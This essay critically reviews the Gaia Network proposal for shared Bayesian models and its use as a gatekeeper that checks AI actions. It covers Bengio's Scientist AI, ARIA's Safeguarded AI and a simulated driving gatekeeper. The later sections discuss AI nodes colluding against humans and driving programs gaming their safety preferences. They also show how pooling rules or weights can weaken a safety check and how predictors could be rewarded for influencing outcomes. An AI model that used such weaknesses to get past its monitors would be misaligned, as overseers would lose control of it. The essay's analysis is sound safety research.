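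Most researchers can't work for years on the hope of a prize, so Kaufmann also wants to use FER for grants. "Metascience" models would learn how FER flows through the network and predict where more data or better models would increase it most. Funders and researchers could consult the same forecasts, so researchers would have less of an advantage in judging how promising their own projects are. Kaufmann acknowledges that nobody cares about FER for its own sake, but says the same is true of money.

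Credit is harder to compare between fields because, as Kaufmann notes, their modelling habits differ. He suggests dividing each field's credit by a normalisation constant, but this wouldn't correct even a simple difference, such as a habit of starting with vaguer priors. If the node in the example had started with a prior variance of 10,000 instead of 100, the accurate import would have received 3.52 nats of credit rather than 2.78. The vaguer prior adds the same 0.74 nats to every import's credit, and dividing by a constant wouldn't remove that addition. If the constant were the field's average FER, every field would also come out equally productive by construction, so the scores wouldn't help a funder choose between fields.

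Nats don't measure importance either. If two doses of a drug are equally likely to be the lethal one, learning which it is earns 0.69 nats, a quarter of what the maize study earned. Kaufmann distinguishes "epistemic" impact, which nats measure, from "pragmatic" impact, which means better decisions, but the prize example covers only epistemic impact.

### The proposed market

The working notes go further than the primer and sketch a market. Each node would keep a private ledger of who supplied each piece of information and what it was worth to the node. It would use this ledger to calculate its willingness to pay, which is the value it expects one more data point from a given source to have. A node with the vague prior would expect a measurement with a noise variance of 4 to remove 1.63 nats of uncertainty. Once it had the accurate import, it would expect the same measurement to remove only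 0.35 nats.

The seller would set a minimum price to cover its data and computing costs, or set it at zero to provide the data as a public good. If the minimum were 0.5 nats, the first of these nodes would buy and the other wouldn't. The buyer and seller would agree on a price between the minimum and the most the buyer would pay. The seller would then hand over the data, and the buyer would credit the seller with that many nats on a shared public ledger. The notes call this currency FERN. Many nodes would charge FERN for their services, so a node would need to supply useful information to buy much.

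According to the notes, it is normal for a buyer to overpay sometimes, because it agrees to the price before seeing the data. A buyer that keeps getting bad data from a source will learn to distrust that source and offer less next time, and buyers could be paid to warn others about such sources.

Fixing prices in advance protects buyers from bad luck but makes them easier to cheat. In *Bayesian Regression Markets*, Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023) designed a market where a buyer pays data owners for improving its forecasts. They found that the guarantees of earlier designs held only on average, so participants could face considerable financial losses in a single round with few observations. They therefore proposed paying for the information gain a contribution is expected to provide. But Sim and colleagues show that a source can inflate one such measure, the information gained about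 a model's parameters, by duplicating its data.

The market is also meant to encourage general models. Suppose Alice's node has an excellent model of her farm in Wisconsin that applies nowhere else. Nobody would buy it as it stands, and anyone who adapted it would owe her nothing for the adapted version's value. She would earn more by separating what is true of all maize from what is specific to her fields. Bob's node in New Zealand could then use her general estimates directly, and she could use his. According to the notes, a market might produce such compatible models only slowly, and free "science hubs" could help by publishing reference models and collecting everyone's estimates.

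One contributor to the notes was "quite certain" that trading FERN would not by itself produce good credit assignment, and expected each domain to need its own complicated engineering. The notes also leave open how to divide credit when several updates reach a node at once through different parts of its model. In the December post, Leventov and Kaufmann raise the related question of whether passing messages between neighbouring nodes is enough for credit to reach the right contributors. They also say that the step from keeping accounts in free energy to trading in it is unfinished.

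### Would the network converge on the truth?

Leventov and Kaufmann's argument in the December post has two parts that support each other. The first is that the network will approach the truth as long as nodes can use trust models to filter out bad contributions. Nodes would keep updating the shared estimates with new observations, which would eventually contradict any errors that matter in practice.

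Filtering also gets easier as the network becomes more accurate. Bad models add to the record but can't erase the good ones, so nodes can go back through the history, give low-quality models less weight and recover what they had before. A more accurate network also attracts more users, who have more reason to maintain it. Leventov and Kaufmann compare this to open-source software, and to an immune system that grows stronger as it meets more threats.

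This loop can also reinforce errors, because the trust models are models on the network, built partly from its contents. If most of a node's information about maize is right, it can easily identify a bad study, but if most of it is wrong, the same procedure will mark down the good studies. The argument therefore holds only if the network starts out mostly right or has enough independent observations to recover.

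It also treats contamination as noise, but errors shared across studies don't average out as noise does. If a hundred studies each have an independent error of about 2 units, their average will be off by only about 0.2. But suppose the studies and the receiving node all use yield monitors that read 5 units too high. If the true gain is 18, the node observes 23. A biased study reporting 22 with a variance of 4 then earns 3.76 nats, while the accurate study reporting 17 earns only 1.58. More studies with the same bias would make the network more confident in the wrong answer. Someone trying to mislead the network would therefore introduce shared errors rather than random ones.

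A deeper problem is that nodes may never agree on whom to trust. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, studied two people who see the same endless series of signals about some fact. If both know exactly how the signals relate to the fact, they eventually agree, whatever their priors. But if they are even slightly unsure about this, they may disagree substantially forever.

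Suppose that, over the long run, 60% of trials of a strain report success. One node's model assumes that trials are fairly strict, so it treats a 60% rate as three times as likely if the strain works as if it doesn't. Another node's model assumes that trials are probably biased in the product's favor, so it treats the same rate as three times as likely if the strain doesn't work. Starting from even odds, the first node assigns a 75% probability to the strain working, and the second assigns 25%. More trials would only confirm the 60% rate, so they wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

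Acemoglu and colleagues' two observers do come to agree on how often each signal will appear in future. Two Gaia nodes in that position would predict the next report equally well and receive the same FER for it, even though they had reached different conclusions about whether the strain works. FER therefore couldn't show which node had the better metamodel.

Under this result, whether disagreement persists depends on how much probability the observers give to unlikely readings of the signals. It can persist when those probabilities fall off slowly, but in the paper's main example it doesn't when they fall off as fast as in a normal distribution. Beliefs can also stay close for a long time before they drift apart. In the maize case, somebody could settle the disagreement by checking some of the trials against a carefully weighed harvest, but that check would have to come from outside the stream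 of reports.

Leventov and Kaufmann's best reply is that nothing on the network is final. The history is append-only and every weight can be revised, so once somebody discovers that the yield monitors read too high, nodes can correct for it. They also warn against models that give any possibility a probability of exactly zero, because no evidence could then raise that probability. These are good features, but they only make errors easier to repair once somebody has found them. Leventov and Kaufmann said in December that they had extensive indirect evidence for their heuristic argument and were still seeking direct evidence.

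### Collusion

In the comments on the primer, a reader asked how the network would keep out bad actors. Leventov answered that collusion detection and trust modelling "don't trivially follow from the basic architecture" and would need specific mechanisms in the protocol, which the project had not yet developed. He thought these mechanisms were feasible but called this a research bet. He was optimistic because he thought Gaia could satisfy six principles that Eric Drexler, one of the people behind OAA, had set out for preventing collusion among AI systems. He added that the principles still needed formal proofs.

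The December post describes a more serious form of the problem, in which AI nodes collude against humans. Leventov and Kaufmann leave open whether the network should admit highly general AI systems at all, since these might be able to defeat its safeguards. Leventov also expected the network to need conventional governance for a very long time, "if not forever", with courts and other existing institutions dealing with some of the bad behaviour.

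## Could the network judge whether an AI's action is safe, and what has been tested?

Programs called decision engines would act on the network's estimates, querying the network to simulate and compare possible actions. Kaufmann expects most of the demand for the network's models to come from these programs.

His first example is the manager of Ada's Acres, now a large farm in the US Midwest. The soil is getting poorer, the weeds are becoming resistant to herbicide and the weather is volatile, so the manager is considering regenerative farming. The farm's software includes a "digital twin", a simulation of the farm that learns from agronomy experiments and from every other farm on the network. The manager can use it to test seeds, products and practices before buying anything.

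Suppose the engine predicts that the usual methods will yield 10 tonnes per hectare in a normal year, with a 10% chance of crop failure each year. It predicts 9 tonnes and a 3% chance for regenerative methods. The usual methods look better for next season, but over ten years, if the years are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 65% with them and 26% with regenerative methods. The manager still has to decide how much yield to give up for the lower risk.

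Kaufmann calls the other farms' experience "natural experiments", but those farmers chose their own methods, so the engine's causal model would have to correct for differences between the farms, such as soil quality.

In the second example, the head of Acme Foods wants to protect the company's supply chain from drought. Acme's suppliers give it limited access to their nodes, so it can run one query across all of them under different assumptions about climate and pests. The result is a Pareto frontier, the set of investment plans that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. But the suppliers would know that their answers affect where Acme spends its money, so they could exaggerate their drought risk to attract investment or hide it to avoid losing a contract. Kaufmann suggests that decision engines could also design contracts that better align the parties' goals,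 but leaves the details to a future paper.

### From a farm's plan to an AI's plan

Kaufmann's step to AI safety starts from a proposal by Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI. Bengio wanted to build an "AI scientist", a probabilistic model of the world that would check every high-stakes action an AI agent proposed. Kaufmann argues that the Gaia Network and its decision engines could do the same job. An engine would find the models relevant to the proposed action, simulate its consequences and compare them with the preferences and safety limits that people had already entered for their own purposes. The estimated risk would be a sum over models:

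risk of the action = Σ (weight of the model × probability of harm under that model)

Suppose one model has a weight of 0.9 and gives a 0.1% probability of harm, while another has a weight of 0.1 and gives a 20% probability. The combined risk is 0.09% + 2% = 2.09%, nearly all of it from the second model, which is probably wrong. A cautious gatekeeper should work this way, because a 10% chance that the second model is right is a good reason to hold off.

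Kaufmann's pooling rule would lose most of this warning. Suppose the harm is a pesticide exceeding its safe limit in a river, and both models predict its concentration with equally wide normal distributions. The limit is then 3.09 standard deviations above the first model's mean and 0.84 above the second's. If the engine averages the means using the same weights, the limit is 2.87 standard deviations above the pooled mean, and the estimated risk falls to 0.21%. A gatekeeper with a 1% threshold would block the pesticide under the earlier calculation and allow it under this one.

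The design addresses this by letting rival models coexist on the network. An engine could query each one separately and average the harms they predict. But Kaufmann is wary of pooled distributions with several peaks, which he takes as a sign that a parameter covers several categories and needs redefining. That makes sense for strains of maize, but in a safety check two peaks may reflect two theories about the same thing, and the engine needs both theories.

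Keeping dissenting models also means that a single one can block every action. A model that predicts certain disaster from every action needs a weight of only 1% to push every action over a 1% threshold. The estimated risk therefore depends heavily on the weights. In the first example, lowering the pessimistic model's weight from 0.1 to 0.01 would reduce the risk from 2.09% to 0.3%. Ordinary data may not settle the weights if the models differ only about situations that nobody has observed.

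### Where Bengio's project stands

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build what he now calls Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out its design and a formal argument for its safety. Its central component, the Predictor, is a neural network that estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. Before training, software would turn a manufacturer's claim such as "this pesticide is harmless" into a record that the manufacturer wrote those words. The Predictor would then treat the truth of the claim as one possible explanation of why the manufacturer made it. This should make the Predictor less likely to imitate people or tell them what they want to hear.

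The Predictor can also serve as a guardrail. It compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it abstains, and blocks the action if the difference in log-odds exceeds a threshold. In the pesticide example, if abstaining carried a 0.1% risk, a 2.09% risk from acting would mean odds about 21 times as high. Comparing the two also makes a model that predicts disaster whatever anyone does less likely to block the action, because its prediction raises both odds.

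Bengio and colleagues prove that the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor, one that would systematically underestimate harm, is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error before training favours some over others, and C is the factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that it is plausible that both numbers are small, but they do not base this on measurements of a trained system.

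Their case for a small C depends on a rule that would be hard to apply to Gaia. Training must never favour a Predictor because of what happened after people used its predictions. The rule even forbids choosing between versions by their errors after deployment, because that could reward a system for steering the world. Gaia's nodes would make this kind of choice, since they would favour models that had predicted the nodes' own harvests well. If a model's advice led farmers to irrigate heavily and all plant the same variety, their harvests would become easier to predict, and the model would earn credit for accuracy it had partly created. The quick feedback that keeps Gaia's crop models accurate could also reward them for influencing farmers.

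Much of Scientist AI is still unfinished. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for the software that rewrites the training data, but no completed algorithm. They leave open whether the data would contain enough information to recognise a particular hazard. Their guarantee covers only a single Predictor, and they leave the safety of several interacting Predictors to future work. A distributed version like Gaia would need to solve that problem from the start.

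Kaufmann had hoped to avoid the cost of building a central gatekeeper from scratch, but LawZero has attracted funding for one. It began with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems. In September 2026, *ALL IN 2026* (Fortin, 2026) reported that Canada and Germany would give it up to $300 million.

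### How Safeguarded AI changed course

The first Gaia post tried to make Dalrymple's OAA plan practical. Dalrymple went on to lead Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Nora Ammann, who has since become the programme's director, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the original 2024 thesis aimed to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical domains. Part of the programme was to develop languages and tools for writing models of the world and checking proofs about them, and another part was to build specialised AI systems that used those tools.

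In November 2025, Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that frontier AI had advanced so quickly that it made more sense to improve the tools and let general AI systems use them. ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have built specialised systems, according to its *Funded projects*. The programme had also planned to deploy AI with quantitative safety guarantees in physical systems, but ARIA announced a shift towards cybersecurity in *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA now backs the programme with £59 million and wants fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems.

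Cybersecurity suits this approach because a program's code already describes precisely what the program does. Farms and food supplies have no such description, so the change leaves unsolved Gaia's original problem of how to get trustworthy models of them.

### The Fangorn pilot

Digital Gaia built a prototype called Fangorn in the first half of 2023, before either forum post. Each node covered one polygon of land. It selected a model and data sources, estimated the model's parameters, forecast the land's condition and, where the model supported it, recommended actions. It also shared its estimates with other nodes.

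The main partner was Savimbo, a conservation organisation that manages community-led farming projects in Colombia. The team used ChatGPT with GPT-4 to turn knowledge from experts, scientific literature and field reports into a probabilistic program. Fangorn combined this program with public satellite data and the projects' own reports to assess each project's past and future performance. Donors and environmental credit buyers could use these assessments to decide which projects to fund.

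Kaufmann and Leventov concluded that connecting real decisions to a shared model was possible, valuable and "not that difficult". The pilot supports the first claim, since the software ran on real projects. To show that it was valuable, they would have needed to compare the software's forecasts with later measurements, or funders' choices with and without it, and they report neither comparison. The self-reported data are also a weakness, because projects stood to gain from a good assessment. Satellite images could expose a false claim about tree cover, but they would be much less help in checking what a farmer had put on the soil.

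Fangorn did not become a production platform because it lacked funding, and the prototype left out some crucial parts of the full design. Free-energy trading and defences against collusion were unfinished when the forum posts appeared, so the pilot could not show whether the network's credit system works among strangers.

### A simulated test on a highway

In February 2025, Kaufmann and three co-authors published a simulation of AI gatekeepers for self-driving cars. Walters and colleagues gave each gatekeeper a set of preferences about outcomes and hid these from the car's driving program, which makes it harder for the program to learn to game them. The gatekeeper simulates possible futures and calculates "cumulative risk exposure":

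risk = Σ γᵗ × (expected mismatch with preferences at step t ± uncertainty at step t ÷ β)

The factor γ gives later steps less weight, and β sets how much preferences count relative to uncertainty. Walters and colleagues suggest using a plus sign for safety-critical uses, so that the formula penalises uncertain futures. A minus sign rewards exploration instead.

The highway had 24 cars, twelve of them background traffic. The other twelve started in a reckless "Hotshot" style that allowed tailgating and aggressive lane changes, and either four or all twelve had gatekeepers. Every five steps, the gatekeepers simulated 128 futures, each ten steps long, and scored them for speed, safe distances and collisions. Each gatekeeper then replaced its risk estimate with the average for its neighbourhood. It switched its car to a "Defensive" style when the risk rose above 2.2, and back to Hotshot when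 it fell below 1.8. Walters and colleagues ran each configuration 1,200 times for up to 80 steps, and compared the results with runs in which all twelve cars kept one style.

With gatekeepers on all twelve cars, crashes stayed close to the all-Defensive level for the first half of the run and then diverged from it. During that first half, the cars drove almost as fast as Hotshots. Around step 25, their combined loss, which counts both slow driving and danger, was substantially lower than with either fixed style. Typically only 10% to 40% of the cars were in Defensive mode at any time. With four gatekeepers, crashes were only "slightly but measurably" below the all-Hotshot level. The paper plots crashes as curves without giving counts, so it is hard to tell how large the differences in crashes were.

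The abstract's claim of "significant positive externalities" even when few cars have gatekeepers seems too strong for a slight improvement. A run also ended when one of four tracked cars with gatekeepers crashed, so the crash results appear to reflect the safety of those cars more than benefits to everyone else.

The larger limitation is that the gatekeepers could observe the whole simulated road. Walters and colleagues also assumed that their measure of loss was accurate, so they dropped the uncertainty terms. That left the expected loss over the next ten steps, discounted by γ, which engineers could calculate without any theory of free energy. The earlier sum over models was reduced to one model with a weight of 1. The gatekeepers exchanged risk estimates, but they did not have to find models, judge strangers or weigh a dissenting forecast. The experiment is a reasonable test of switching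 policies at a risk threshold, but it assumes the accurate world model that the Gaia Network is supposed to supply.

### Would anyone join?

Covarrubias's objections under the primer were mostly about adoption. He thought the plan would need unprecedented coordination, because it would change how people plan, fund, do and publish science. Businesses and individuals would also have to be persuaded to adopt it before AI became dangerous. He wrote that few scientists know Bayesian methods well and even fewer want to use them. He asked why scientists would change how they work to join a network that offered little at first, and why companies building artificial general intelligence would comply with it.

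Leventov agreed that the project was ambitious and unlikely to succeed overall. He replied that the first users would be by far the hardest to persuade, and that they could benefit from model-based decisions before any network existed. If enough organisations used such models, he said, the benefits of sharing would be large enough for something like Gaia to emerge "by default". He also conceded that the plan was not feasible without AI tools to do most of the hard work, but said that OAA depended on them even more. He said OAA would need AI to automate at least 99% of the technical work of translating current science into infra-Bayesian terms.

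Covarrubias accepted some of this. He was even more sceptical of OAA, and he dropped a comparison with cryptocurrency projects, which he considered a weak argument. He had also suspected Gaia of being a solution in search of a problem, because it began outside AI safety. Leventov replied that the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on governance, had made a similar move successfully, and Covarrubias found this "decently convincing". But he thought the "by default" argument rested on many hidden premises. He also still doubted that the project was feasible, though he said a convincing prototype could address this.

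The labour part of the objection has weakened since then. GPT-4 could already help draft Fangorn's model in 2023, and by late 2025 ARIA was confident enough in general AI systems to stop funding specialised ones for its modelling tools. AI systems might build nodes from published papers, in which case most scientists wouldn't need to learn Bayesian methods or join the network. But if one AI system wrote a thousand nodes and misread the same definition each time, the nodes would share an error, as with the faulty yield monitors. Somebody would still have to check the models against data, and many published papers don't include their data.

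Cheap labour does not make AI companies comply. Leventov suggested that they might become convinced that the approach was safe, or that a broad consensus might coerce them, perhaps economically. He rightly added that any AI safety plan faces the problem of compliance, but the problem is greater for Gaia than for most because Kaufmann had presented the network's independence from political will as one of its main advantages. A farmer pays for a yield forecast because it is useful, but an AI company whose product fails a safety check has a commercial reason to ignore the result, so the plan needs regulators or customers who insist on the check.

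### What became of the project

In January 2024, Kaufmann described the Gaia Consortium as growing. He listed existing software it could use, including Ocean Protocol and DefraDB for decentralised data and computing, and Sentient Hubs for decision support. The Fangorn platform was "coming soon". He and Leventov had also promised a complete paper with engineering and research roadmaps, and the primer added plans for papers on the market for knowledge and on contracts designed by decision engines.

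In February 2025, Walters and colleagues still cited the two forum posts for the Gaia Protocol, so the complete paper had probably not appeared by then. Kaufmann listed his affiliation as Primordia, a company in Cascais, Portugal. Walters and Kopinski listed Gaia Lab, and Kopinski also listed a university of applied sciences in Meschede, Germany. The paper by Walters and colleagues says that some of its authors are affiliated with the Gaia Protocol, but it does not mention the consortium.
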